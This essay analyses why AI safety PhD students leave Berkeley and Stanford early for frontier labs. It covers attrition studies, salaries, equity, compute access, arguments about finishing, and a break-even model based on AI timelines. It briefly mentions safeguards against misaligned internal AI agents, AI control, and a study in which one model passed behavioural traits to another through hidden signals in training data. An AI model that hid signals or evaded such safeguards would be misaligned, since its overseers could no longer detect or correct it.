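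Younger researchers are much more likely to leave academia. In the early 2000s, about 3.1 per cent of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry each year, rising to 4.4 per cent in 2010 and 6.6 per cent in 2021. Among those aged 40 and over, the rate rose from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. About 70 per cent of those who moved stayed in industry over the next five years, but a sizeable minority go back.

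At 6.6 per cent a year, 29 per cent of a group would leave within five years. This rate counts people who move from academia to industry, including professors who resign and students paid as research assistants who finish the degree and then join a company such as Google. Akcigit and colleagues don't separate these people from students who leave without a degree, so the figure isn't a dropout rate for PhD students. Some students aren't counted at all, because certain stipends don't appear in the employment records.

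After 2017, the yearly rate at which researchers under 40 moved to large, old companies (at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business) rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent. Some of that rise may be due to Google, which joined this group when it turned 20 in 2018. The rate for all other employers, including OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (founded in 2021), stayed flat at 2.6 per cent. Nothing in the study suggests that moves to younger companies were becoming more frequent before 2022.

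Between 2001 and 2021, the pay gap between the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry and the best-paid 1 per cent in academia grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the industry group rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million, while pay for the academic group rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Average academic pay for AI researchers fell by 22 per cent after inflation, although part of that fall probably reflects a growing number of PhD students and adjuncts in the sample.

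The researchers compared people who moved from a university to industry with people who moved between universities, matching them by field, age and year. This is a better comparison than one with academics who stayed put, because everyone in it was willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry earned 63 per cent more than those who changed universities. They published about 64 per cent fewer papers, were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, and obtained roughly six times as many patents.

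It is unclear whether the result on papers applies to early leavers. The comparison included only people with four years of university employment before the move and four years in industry after it, so someone who left a PhD after two and a half years would normally not qualify. The moves also took place between 2004 and 2018, so few of them can have been to safety teams.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied a larger group, about 150,000 computer science researchers, using their online job histories. Among PhD graduates, the share working in academia three years after the degree fell from about 61 to 47 per cent between 2005 and 2020. The share at six big technology companies rose from 5 to 11 per cent. The six include Alphabet, Google's parent company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

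Their most relevant result concerns students still at university. They looked at 18,000 people submitting for the first time to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They estimated the effect of acceptance by comparing authors whose papers had received similar reviews. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. So companies respond to what students publish, sometimes after a single paper. But many students graduate within three years of their first ICLR paper, so the estimate doesn't show how many left without the degree.

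Miserocchi and colleagues also found that publishing fell by about 57 per cent five years after a move to one of the six companies, compared with people who took tenure-track jobs. The decline was smaller for AI papers (46 per cent) than for other computer science papers (65 per cent). The two studies use different data and comparison groups, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that researchers who join technology companies publish much less. Safety teams could be an exception, but neither study examined them separately.

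### Has it grown since 2022?

The number of early leavers can grow simply because there are more PhD students. The 63 departments and schools that the Computing Research Association follows had 8,059 computer science doctoral students in 2020 and 10,056 in 2025. If each student's chance of leaving stayed the same, that increase of about a quarter should produce about a quarter more leavers. The 2021 intake was also unusually large, about 40 per cent above that of 2020, and those students were in their second to fourth years when Burns, Treutlein and Jenner left. These are national figures, and the relevant groups at Berkeley and Stanford may have grown faster or slower.

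The growth in safety jobs is the other reason to expect more early leavers. Treutlein's employer, Anthropic, didn't exist before 2021. If the labs fill a constant share of their safety jobs with students who haven't finished the PhD, the number of early leavers will rise in step with hiring. None of the three main labs publishes a yearly headcount for its safety teams, so the exact size of this increase is impossible to calculate.

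We can still check whether the known cases are too concentrated in recent years for growth to explain. Four cases from 2016 to 2025 are reasonably clear: Ziegler, Burns, Treutlein and Jenner. Counting Ziegler's 2018 case is generous, since he left Stanford before he had the job. The other three joined their labs in the last three years of that decade. If Toyer and Watkins also started work before receiving their degrees, and if Watkins joined a safety team, five of six cases would fall in those three years.

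The table shows how often chance alone would put at least that many cases in 2023–2025. One column assumes that there were 25 per cent more students in those years and that each was as likely to leave as before. The other uses an illustrative tripling of safety teams' yearly hiring and assumes that the same share of hires as before had left their PhDs early.

| Known cases | 25 per cent more students | Three times as much safety hiring |
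|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 since 2023 | 13 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 5 of 6 since 2023 | 2 per cent | 18 per cent |

Growth in enrolment alone is a poor explanation, especially if Toyer and Watkins count. Growth in hiring would be enough to explain the result if safety teams expanded as much as the table assumes. Four or six cases can establish little, since two unknown graduation dates are enough to move the result in the first column from unremarkable to fairly striking.

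The calculation also assumes that cases are equally easy to find in every year, which probably isn't true. Safety teams attract far more public attention than they did in 2018. A student who left for OpenAI in 2019 and never became well known could easily be missing, which would make recent years look busier by comparison.

So the number of early leavers has probably risen since 2022, mostly because there are more safety jobs to leave for. These figures can't show whether a student with a given offer is now more likely to accept it before finishing. The number could later fall. In the larger sample of the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, departments admitted 12.8 per cent fewer new doctoral students in 2025 than in 2024, so within two or three years fewer students will be at the stage at which Jenner and Treutlein left.

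## Why do students go before they finish?

Very little is known about which benefits of leaving early persuaded these students to go, although much is known about the benefits themselves. Jenner, Treutlein and Burns have given no known public explanation. Among those who left earlier, Schulman wanted to be able to discuss artificial general intelligence, and Ziegler left without an offer from OpenAI.

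Almost all the other accounts come from professors, recruiters and reporters describing AI students or AI researchers in general. These are decent evidence of which incentives are strong, but not of what any particular student was thinking. People also rarely give money as a reason in public, even when it is one.

### Pay

Stanford pays its research and teaching assistants at least $58,460 for twelve months of half-time work in 2026–27, according to Stanford University's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions*. Stanford University's *Salary & TAL Tables* allow individual schools and programmes to pay more. Berkeley's pay depends on which of six steps a student is on. The University of California's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* runs from $3,174 to $4,480 a month for half-time work from October 2026, or about $38,100 to $53,800 a year. It is unknown which step EECS uses.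 A student whose advisor can fund three months of full-time summer work would earn another $9,500 to $13,400.

Stanford pays its doctoral students poorly compared with industry, but well for the field. The median fellowship in US computer science departments was $34,000 for nine months in 2025–26, according to the Computing Research Association. Stanford's minimum comes to about $43,800 for nine months.

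The labs advertise safety jobs at several times a doctoral stipend. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) has the lowest range, $174,000 to $253,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* starts at $250,000, and its *Researcher, Alignment* starts at $295,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* has the highest starting figure, $350,000. All four jobs also come with equity.

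The table shows what two more years of study would cost in forgone salary. It uses the bottom of each range, because someone straight from a PhD programme is unlikely to start at the top. For a Stanford student with an offer from Anthropic, the calculation is

2 × ($350,000 − $58,460) = $583,080.

| Employer and role | Posted salary | Two years' forgone pay, Stanford | Two years' forgone pay, Berkeley |
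|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | $231,000 | $240,000–$272,000 |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | $250,000–$445,000 | $383,000 | $392,000–$424,000 |
| OpenAI, Alignment | $295,000–$500,000 | $473,000 | $482,000–$514,000 |
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | $350,000–$500,000 | $583,000 | $592,000–$624,000 |

These figures are before tax, which would narrow the gap, and exclude equity and bonuses. Google DeepMind's target bonus of 15 per cent would add about $52,000 over the two years.

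In financial terms, a student who leaves for a lab gives up little beyond the wages, although universities often point out that the full package is worth much more. The University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the example of a researcher at the Irvine campus who earns $52,212 in a package worth about $90,700, before any benefits for dependants. More than four fifths of the difference is tuition and fees, which a student who leaves no longer owes. Most of the rest is health insurance, which a lab would also provide.

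A doctorate could in principle earn back the $583,000. If it moved someone from the bottom of Anthropic's range to the middle, a difference of $75,000 a year, recovering the money would take almost eight years. It would probably take longer, because two years of experience at the company would likely raise a person's pay too. Finishing to become a professor makes even less financial sense. Professors earn an average of $155,000, according to Sternlicht, which is below the bottom of every range in the table.

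Professors believe pay is drawing students away. Hoffmann told Sternlicht that "the biggest thing to me is the salaries". But the Chicago student's "high six-figure" offer came from ByteDance, and nothing suggests the job was in safety. *AI*, Parekh's newsletter post on the competition for researchers, quotes a report by The Information in which academics put starting pay at companies as high as $1 million. That is at least twice the top of any range in the table, so it presumably includes equity or describes a few exceptional students.

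Pay is a better explanation for leaving university than for joining a safety team. New PhDs can earn over $1 million at a hedge fund, and the labs also hire for non-safety teams. Jenner went to Google DeepMind, which has the lowest posted salaries of the three labs. However, DeepMind's figure comes from a 2026 advertisement for engineers, and he joined as a scientist in 2025. It is also unknown whether he had other offers.

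### Equity

For some early leavers, the shares may have been worth far more than the salary. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, as well as other equity equivalent to 1.1 billion shares. Someone with 12,500 options at that average would have gained about $1 million at the offering price.

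*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires* (Compton, 2026) reported that about 5,300 employees held equity worth $232 billion. The average is nearly $44 million each, but this is misleading because the founders and early staff own so much of the equity. A model-based estimate reported by Cameron implies that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 had holdings above $10 million, and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million.

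A student who turned down Anthropic in 2024 to finish a PhD could therefore have lost much more in equity than in salary. But nobody could have known this in 2024, and what Anthropic gave any particular student who left early isn't public. The prospect of a public offering did influence more experienced people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had privately worried about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission.

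This incentive is now weaker at Anthropic, where new employees can expect equity priced at the company's market value. It never mattered much at Google DeepMind, whose parent company has been public for two decades. It remains at OpenAI, whose listing was only a possibility as of 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

### Access to models and computing power

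Some safety work is possible only inside a lab. Anthropic's alignment researchers assess new models before release, which outsiders can't do unless the company gives them access. Google DeepMind is building safeguards that should work even if the AI agents it uses internally turn out to be misaligned. Testing these safeguards properly requires the company's systems and data on what the agents do there. OpenAI wants its alignment researchers to use successful methods in training and deploying its models, which students can't do from a university.

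Other experiments need very large models. OpenAI is looking for people to study how alignment changes with computing power and data, which requires a series of models up to the largest. Burns's work there also needed large models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested whether weak models could supervise much stronger ones, up to GPT-4. A Berkeley group could have run the same experiment on smaller models, but not on GPT-4 as it was before OpenAI trained it to be an assistant.

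Much safety research doesn't require access to a lab's private models. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which runs a four-month fellowship for people who want to move into safety research. Fellows mainly use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the same paid interfaces as the public. Over 80 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. One project found that a language model can pass on behavioural traits to another through hidden signals in training data, and another built open-source tools for tracing a model's internal circuits. Berkeley examples of such research include Jenner's work on a chess network and Toyer's on prompt injection.

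Fellows have more money for computing than many students. They get about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs, or up to $60,000 for a typical project. If a GPU (a chip used to train and run AI models) cost $2.50 an hour, $15,000 would pay for eight running all month. Giving ten students the same budget for a year would cost an advisor $1.8 million.

There are no published figures for how much compute a safety student at Berkeley or Stanford gets. According to The Information's report, as quoted by Parekh, graduate students in general often have to "scrounge" for GPUs. If that is true of safety students too, a fellow's compute budget would be a big improvement, though it is tiny by a frontier lab's standards.

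The access a lab offers is a strong reason to leave for students who want to test unreleased models or control a company's agents, but a much weaker one for students who study how small networks work. Axios reports that top researchers care about computing power, influence over what companies build, and the freedom to choose their own technical approach. A new hire would get computing power more reliably than influence or freedom.

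### Degree requirements and early offers

None of the safety jobs advertised by the three labs strictly requires a PhD. The wording varies a good deal:

- Anthropic lists "formal certifications or education credentials" among the things candidates need not have, although it also asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.
- OpenAI suggests "a PhD or equivalent experience in research" for its Alignment team.
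- OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, for a senior post at $295,000 to $445,000, describes a PhD, master's degree or equivalent experience as "nice to have but not required".
- OpenAI doesn't mention a degree for its Alignment Science team, but does mention competitive programming and mathematics contests.
- Google DeepMind asks its safety engineers for a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, and for three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research.
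- For a research scientist on its Gemini Safety team, Google DeepMind asks for a PhD "or equivalent practical experience".

The experience requirements could matter more than the degree. OpenAI's senior post requires at least four years in AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or a related field, which few third-year students have. They might meet Google DeepMind's three-year requirement if the company counts doctoral research.

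A PhD may still help an applicant stand out, and the labs don't publish how many of their safety researchers have one. The advertisements do fit Jenner's case, but they only remove a reason to stay, so they don't by themselves explain why students leave.

The labs want proof that someone can do the work, and a good student can have that by the second or third year. Miserocchi and colleagues found that even one accepted conference paper can help. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both seniority and citations, so the comparison doesn't show how much each matters. Still, someone five years into a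 research career is often only just finishing a PhD.

Fellowships and internships let a company see a student's work more directly. Anthropic's fellows work full-time with an Anthropic mentor, and Burns was among the potential mentors for the 2026 cohorts. Anthropic does not guarantee fellows a job, but over 40 per cent of those in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent, so the rate presumably differs between cohorts. Neither source separates PhD students from other fellows or reports how many accepted their offers.

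A PhD student would get such an offer with years of the degree left. They would also have earned about $65,000 in four months, at $3,850 a week, which is more than Stanford's minimum pay for a whole year. A fellowship that starts in May runs into September, so it overlaps with the start of Berkeley's autumn semester. International students may not be able to take this route, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

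Berkeley sometimes encourages the internships that can lead students to leave. Its EECS department tells students that an advisor may recommend a summer internship "for academic or financial reasons", while warning that it could slow their research. An advisor who recommends one because money is short that summer might lose the student permanently.

### Pressures inside the university

A research assistant on an externally funded project at Stanford cost the professor about 45 per cent more in 2026 than in 2016, according to Stanford University (2026). Federal grants to individual researchers did not keep up with inflation over that time. If a grant paid for three students in 2016, one of the same dollar amount would pay for about two today. Stanford has responded by covering more of the tuition.

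When an advisor's funding runs out, a Berkeley student may have to teach more than the degree requires. UC Berkeley EECS has some money for students whose advisors have a temporary shortfall, but says it is limited. A student whose advisor can't fund them has less reason to stay, even if nobody asks them to leave.

Federal research cuts do not explain the known cases well. Burns and Treutlein left before the change of administration that brought the recent cuts, and Jenner started his new job within weeks of it. Jenner and Treutlein also had Open Philanthropy fellowships, so they probably depended less on federal grants than most students.

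The federal funding cuts could matter more for students who started later, but AI groups have some protection. Sternlicht notes that companies fund part of the research, as Google does at Chicago. Johns Hopkins University lost $800 million in federal funding and cut 2,000 jobs, but still planned to enrol 750 PhD students through its new data science and AI institute.

An advisor's departure for a company can also leave students without much supervision, though no known early leaver has given this as the reason. Publication pressure and poor mental health are plausible reasons to leave any PhD, and students have good cause to keep them private, but nobody has measured either among people who join safety teams. Moving to a lab would probably relieve some of the pressure to publish, since researchers who move to industry publish far fewer papers. But it wouldn't remove that pressure everywhere,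 because OpenAI expects its senior misalignment researchers to publish influential papers, internally or externally.

Some students may dislike working alone. Anthropic looks for people who "prefer fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts", and a dissertation is an extensive solo effort. The company says it works as one team on a few large projects. This could be as attractive as the salary to a student who has spent two years on a problem that only their advisor understands.

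These pressures can explain why a student quits, but not why they choose a frontier lab. An unhappy student could just as well join a start-up, a bank or another research group. The pressures probably matter most when a student has a good offer, because they make it easier to accept.

### Why not wait until graduation?

The pay a student forgoes by staying depends on how much of the degree remains. Someone who leaves Berkeley after two and a half years has about three years left, so staying would cost them about one and a half times the amounts in the table. A student with six months left would lose only a quarter of those amounts by staying to finish the doctorate. The financial case for leaving is therefore strongest early, as soon as a student can get an offer.

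The team a student wants to join may also be gone by the time they graduate. OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024. Burns, who worked with its leaders, would have missed it if he had stayed at Berkeley to finish. Even a team that still exists may no longer be hiring. Anthropic asks applicants which teams interest them, and doesn't proceed with an application if none of those teams is hiring.

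Job offers normally come with a deadline, and none of the labs' advertisements mentions holding a place until graduation. A student with an offer has to weigh a certain job now against the chance of a similar one in two or three years. Some students might negotiate a later start, but it is unknown how often the labs agree.

But the risk of missing out is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic advertised much the same alignment job in January, March and June 2026, and the posted salary range rose from $315,000–$340,000 in January to $350,000–$500,000 by March. Lauffer finished his PhD and still got a safety job at Google DeepMind. More jobs may open at Anthropic if its newly rich employees leave, a possibility Palazzolo raises in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*.

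Students may feel the urgency anyway. David Alvarez-Melis, an assistant professor at Harvard, told The Information that everybody feels "a little bit of the fear of missing out" (quoted by Parekh). Axios found that some established researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of building new models. A doctoral student who shares that view would doubt that the same job will be there in three years, however many jobs the labs are advertising now. Other students might leave because they expect advanced AI soon and think that safety research done after graduation could come too late to matter.

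## Is it better to leave or to finish, for someone who wants to make AI safer?

The better choice depends mostly on how much of the PhD is left. A student within about six months of finishing should usually finish, unless they think AI will make their research useless within a year or two. A student with two or three years left and an offer from a good safety team should probably leave if they expect fewer than about five more years in which their work can matter. If they expect ten or more, the choice is close and depends on whether they want to set their own research agenda and whether their advisor is good at teaching them how.

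No study seems to compare safety researchers who left a PhD with similar ones who finished. The evidence consists of arguments, mostly from people defending the path they took, and some simple arithmetic.

### The case for finishing

The fullest argument for the degree is *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan. It presents the views of Adam Gleave, a former PhD student at CHAI. Gleave thinks a PhD is usually the best training for research leads, who choose the questions that others work on, and he considers them among the scarcest people in AI safety. He doesn't think most people in the field need a PhD, and he expects someone who mainly wants to become very good at running experiments to learn faster as an engineer on a great team.

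Gleave's main reason is mentorship. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so a person working alone learns whether an idea was any good only about twice a year. An experienced mentor can often tell straight away how promising a proposal is, so a student who brings an advisor one proposal a week gets feedback on about 50 a year, with reasons. The student can learn to predict the judgement of the advisor and of other professors, postdocs and senior students. Eventually the student will start to disagree with the advisor, which Gleave regards as a sign of progress.

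A mentor can only predict what an experiment would show, and a student may learn very little from 50 predictions by a poor mentor. Gleave accepts this and says it matters enormously where a person does the PhD.

The other reason is autonomy. A PhD student with a hands-off advisor can work on almost anything, and three to five years of funding is long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. At a company, managers often set the agenda, so a junior researcher gets less practice at choosing what to work on.

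Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has no PhD, agrees with this part of the argument. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that PhDs are often better places to learn to set new research agendas, because students can do what they want, while managers in industry are less willing to allow that. This is more persuasive coming from Nanda than from a professor, because he recruits for a lab.

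The origins of the field's ideas also provide some evidence. Bilal Chughtai wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* in January 2025, just before joining a lab's safety team. He observed that most of the promising research agendas began outside the frontier labs, which adopted them later. His example is AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. But it came from Redwood Research, a non-profit, so it is better evidence for working outside a lab than for finishing a doctorate.

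The sharpest criticism of Gleave's essay came from a commenter who thought many PhDs teach students bad methods. The commenter said some programmes give students an incentive to commit fraud, or train them to write obscurely to sound clever. With a bad advisor, the commenter argued, "almost any other job" would be better preparation for research.

Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisors, but he didn't think a PhD without a good one is useless. A PhD teaches some simple habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often found these missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither done a PhD nor had a close mentor. He had also seen many students with flawed advisors, and most of those students became fine researchers. But he acknowledged that universities might have selected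 people who would have done well anywhere.

That admission weakens the whole case for the PhD, because the same selection effect could explain why so many research leads have one. The commenter's objection also applies less to a student who is halfway through, because they already know whether their advisor does honest work, while an applicant has to guess.

Gleave also concedes that becoming a research lead typically takes around five years, so the training looks like a poor investment to someone who expects transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within five years. Someone who expects it in ten years would have about five years left to use the training.

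### The case for leaving

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany. Its main complaint is that most academic papers change nothing. The problem a paper addresses may not matter in practice, or the people who could use the result may never read it. A researcher at a company can put a solution into use directly.

Chughtai says that outside research makes an AI system safer only if somebody who works on that system reads the research, thinks it good enough to change their plans, and then uses it. If each step had a one-in-three chance, about one result in 27 would be used. Inside a lab, persuading the right people is a manager's job, although Chughtai warns that this doesn't always work.

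Being outside a company also makes it harder to know what to work on. People at a company hear about safety problems as they arise, while academics, in the former student's view, sometimes invent a problem and then spend years on it. Nanda gave the example of a monitor that detects when a user is trying to commit a cybercrime. A company will want to know how often it goes off for ordinary users, which papers often don't check, as well as what it costs to run and how many other teams' code it affects. A method that only reads a model's text output is much easier to adopt than one that changes the calculations inside the model.

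The former student also often gave up on experiments for lack of computing power. But in a reply to a reader, apparently the same person called this a "medium-sized deal", because academics can test an idea on a small model and hope that somebody with a larger budget takes it up.

The former student says almost the opposite of Gleave about mentorship. In the former student's account, a PhD student may work alone for months, meeting once a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the topic, while companies offer more contact with managers and colleagues. Both descriptions can be accurate because supervision varies. Nanda thinks the differences between teams are usually larger than the difference between academia and industry. He adds that the most famous professors are often the worst supervisors because they are busy. A student with an offer should therefore compare their own advisor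 with the manager they would work for, and ask people who work for that manager what it is like.

Some of these complaints apply less at Berkeley than in Germany, and the former student says the advice may not apply elsewhere. The essay warns against isolated places in particular, but a commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* noted that Berkeley has historically had the largest concentration of people thinking about existential risk from AI. Gleave worries that PhDs don't teach students to judge whether a project matters for safety, but he makes an exception for programmes where other people care about alignment. A CHAI student is in such a programme, but a student in a general language-model group at Berkeley or Stanford may not be, and has more to gain by leaving.

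The two sides also disagree about whether research leads need the degree. The former student points out that the people leading interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Gleave's impression is that most research leads at the labs have PhDs. Both could be right, and neither gives a count. Two very successful exceptions show that the degree isn't essential, but not that an average student would do as well without it.

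### Starting a PhD and finishing one

Most of this advice is for people deciding whether to start a PhD. A student halfway through has already spent the first years, so the question is whether what they still have to learn is worth the remaining time.

Gleave advises PhD students to spend the first year or two learning to carry out research, often on other people's ideas. After that, they should work more independently on their own ideas and gradually build them into an agenda. By this rough guide, a student who leaves after two and a half years, as Jenner did, would miss much of the training that is supposed to produce research leads. A student with six months left has already had most of that training, so finishing would mostly add the credential, but it would take only those six months.

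Jenner, Treutlein and Burns had early research records, so they may have been further along than most second- or third-year students. Gleave says in his timetable that the dependent phase can be shorter for people with more experience.

People who recommend starting a PhD don't necessarily recommend finishing it. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* encourages applications partly because students can leave when something better comes along, though it warns that leaving might upset the advisor and harm the wider safety community. Before starting, the former student in Germany had planned to reconsider after a while. By then they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work's impact, so they quit. They think more people should quit.

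Nanda gave the most direct answer, telling 80,000 Hours that it is "completely false" that people need to finish their PhD. He sees a PhD as an environment for gaining skills, and thinks a student who gets a better research job at a serious organisation has already achieved the purpose of the degree. He persuaded Josh Engels, an interpretability student at MIT, to drop out a few years early and join his team, though he admitted to being "very biased" about whether that was right.

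Nanda's argument works well for a student whose goal is a research job. It is less convincing for someone who wants to become a research lead, because they could spend years carrying out somebody else's agenda. Nanda says that he gives his team some research autonomy, but that other teams offer much less. How much freedom the job offers is therefore one of the most important things for a student to find out before accepting.

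### A break-even model

A simple model shows how much a student would need to gain from finishing to justify the delay. Suppose they have *T* years left in which their research can still make AI safer, and need two of them to finish the PhD. A year of safety work at a lab counts as 1, and a year of doctoral research counts as a fraction *f*.

A student who leaves now produces *T* in total. A student who stays produces 2*f* while finishing. After that they have *T* − 2 years, each worth 1 + *g*, where *g* is the improvement that comes from having finished. Staying is better if

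2*f* + (*T* − 2)(1 + *g*) > *T*,

which simplifies to

*g* > 2(1 − *f*)/(*T* − 2).

If doctoral work is worth half as much as lab work (*f* = 0.5) and the student has ten useful years left, spending two of them finishing the PhD has to make each later year at least 12.5 per cent more valuable to match leaving. That gain is relative to spending the two years at the lab, where the student would also have learned a lot.

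With *r* years left instead of two, the condition becomes *g* > *r*(1 − *f*)/(*T* − *r*). The table gives the required gain when *f* = 0.5. The last row is for someone about to start the PhD, assuming it takes five years.

| Time needed to finish | 4 useful years left | 10 useful years left | 20 useful years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 years | 50% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 3 years | 150% | 21% | 9% |
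| 5 years (starting now) | Impossible | 50% | 17% |

Nobody has measured how much more useful a researcher's work becomes if they finish the PhD. Researchers differ so much in how useful their work is that a gain of 3 or 6 per cent seems easy to achieve, even if the only benefit is that more people take the work seriously. A gain of 50 per cent from the last two years would be remarkable, although it might happen if the student learned to choose good problems in those years.

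The required gain depends heavily on *f*. A student who is already doing good safety research might have an *f* of 0.9, which reduces the required gain at ten years from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent. A student who is miserable, or whose thesis has little to do with safety, might have an *f* of 0.2 and need a gain of 20 per cent. If the student's own project is more valuable than the work they would do at the lab, *f* is above 1 and they should stay even if finishing teaches them nothing.

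Gleave and Nanda both lean toward the common view that personal fit matters more than timelines in decisions about PhDs. Gleave says the best option on one path usually beats the typical option on another by a wide margin. In the model, fit does matter more if AI is at least a decade away. For a student with two years left, having twenty useful years instead of ten lowers the gain needed to justify finishing by only about 7 percentage points, which is less than the difference between a good and a bad PhD. But having four years instead of ten raises it by 37.5 points, so timelines matter at least as much as fit if AI could arrive in four years.

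### How many useful years are left?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein did his PhD at Berkeley and now works at Anthropic. In a talk to researchers, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025), he described a graduate student who expected artificial general intelligence in about three years but planned to finish the PhD in another couple of years, do a postdoc, and then see what faculty jobs were available. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student held one belief in conversation and another when planning a life. In the model, if there are three useful years left and finishing takes two, the PhD would have to double the value of the remaining year to be worth finishing.

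He also argued that short timelines change which projects are worth doing. A student could work extremely hard for two years on something that, by the end, an AI system could do in three days. He recommended targeted projects in fairly large collaborations instead. He recognised that this advice discourages open-ended exploration, and he found that "horrifying". If he is right, his argument undermines Gleave's case, because the freedom to explore is much of what a PhD offers and a lab often doesn't.

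*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) responds to a similar warning from an Anthropic researcher. Chu argues that if people stop training as experts, the humans who are supposed to oversee AI will fall further behind the research frontier, until they can no longer correct AI's mistakes. Chu therefore expects experts with sound judgement to become more valuable. This is a good reason to think human work could remain useful after AI can do most research, which would make *T* larger than a forecast of AI's arrival suggests. It is a weaker reason to finish a PhD rather than join a safety team, since people can build expertise in either place.

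Some people make the timelines argument about education in general. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus, who told Forbes that if AI will automate a person's career by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year lost from that career. That reasoning fits undergraduates better than PhD students, who spend most of their time on research. In the model, an undergraduate's *f* is about zero.

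Commenters on Gleave's essay also disagreed about what it means to expect transformative AI "within ten years". One pointed out that it could then come in one year or nine, not just in about ten, so somebody who trains for five years first might never get to use the training. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that if a PhD made someone's research three times as good, doing it for half as long would still be worth more. That would be a gain of 200 per cent, well above the 50 per cent that someone starting now would need, according to the table. But the tripling is only a guess, and the commenter who offered it doesn't recommend PhDs that contribute nothing to alignment.

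Forecasts of AI progress vary enough to support either leaving or finishing. Introducing a May 2026 interview with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, Qureshi reported that some leading researchers saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would start to automate AI research by the end of 2028. Todd's three scenarios range from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. Sohl-Dickstein described a 2023 survey in which contributors to the major AI conferences saw a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by about 2045, some twenty years sooner than in the 2022 survey. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that a 2025 survey would have put the date in the early 2030s.

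If useful human research ended in 2028, a student who needed two more years would finish as it ended or later. If it ended in 2045, a gain of only about 6 per cent would be enough to justify finishing. However, none of these forecasts is about when safety researchers will stop being useful. After AI starts to automate research, people might have a great deal of safety work to do or very little.

For a student who is unsure how many useful years they have left, averaging the percentages in the table overstates the required gain. If they think four and twenty years are equally likely, and need two years to finish, the average of the two required gains is 28 per cent. The correct answer is 10 per cent, because the improvement would apply to eighteen years of work in the long scenario and only two in the short one. Long scenarios therefore count for more than their probability suggests, which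 favours finishing.

The strongest reply is that a year of work could be worth more if there is little time, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and mistakes will be harder to correct. If each year in the four-year scenario were five times as valuable as a year in the twenty-year one, the required gain would rise from 10 to 21 per cent. Nanda thinks the safety community should put much of its effort into short timelines, partly because a lot of that work would be useful anyway. But Nanda also thinks it would be a mistake to do no work that takes longer to become useful, and Todd likewise thinks not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline. A student who agrees could reasonably stay because many others have left.

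### What the model leaves out

In the model, leaving is permanent, but some students can go back. Stanford may hold a place for up to two years, while Berkeley requires readmission and a professor's support. Being able to return makes leaving less risky, especially for students who aren't sure they will like the job. A student who turns down a lab's offer may also get another one later, as Lauffer's job at Google DeepMind after his PhD suggests. It helps to ask whether the PhD place or the job offer would be harder to get back. For a strong student at Berkeley whose advisor is out of money, the PhD place may well be harder.

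The degree also opens some careers that the model can't represent as a percentage. Professors need a PhD, so someone who wants to run an academic safety group has to finish, regardless of the break-even calculation. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* adds that government agencies care more about credentials than small start-ups do, because many large organisations can't judge technical ability for themselves.

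Lab experience can also lead to public roles. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute after working at OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are two prominent people among thousands of lab employees, so their careers show that such a move is possible but not how easy it is.

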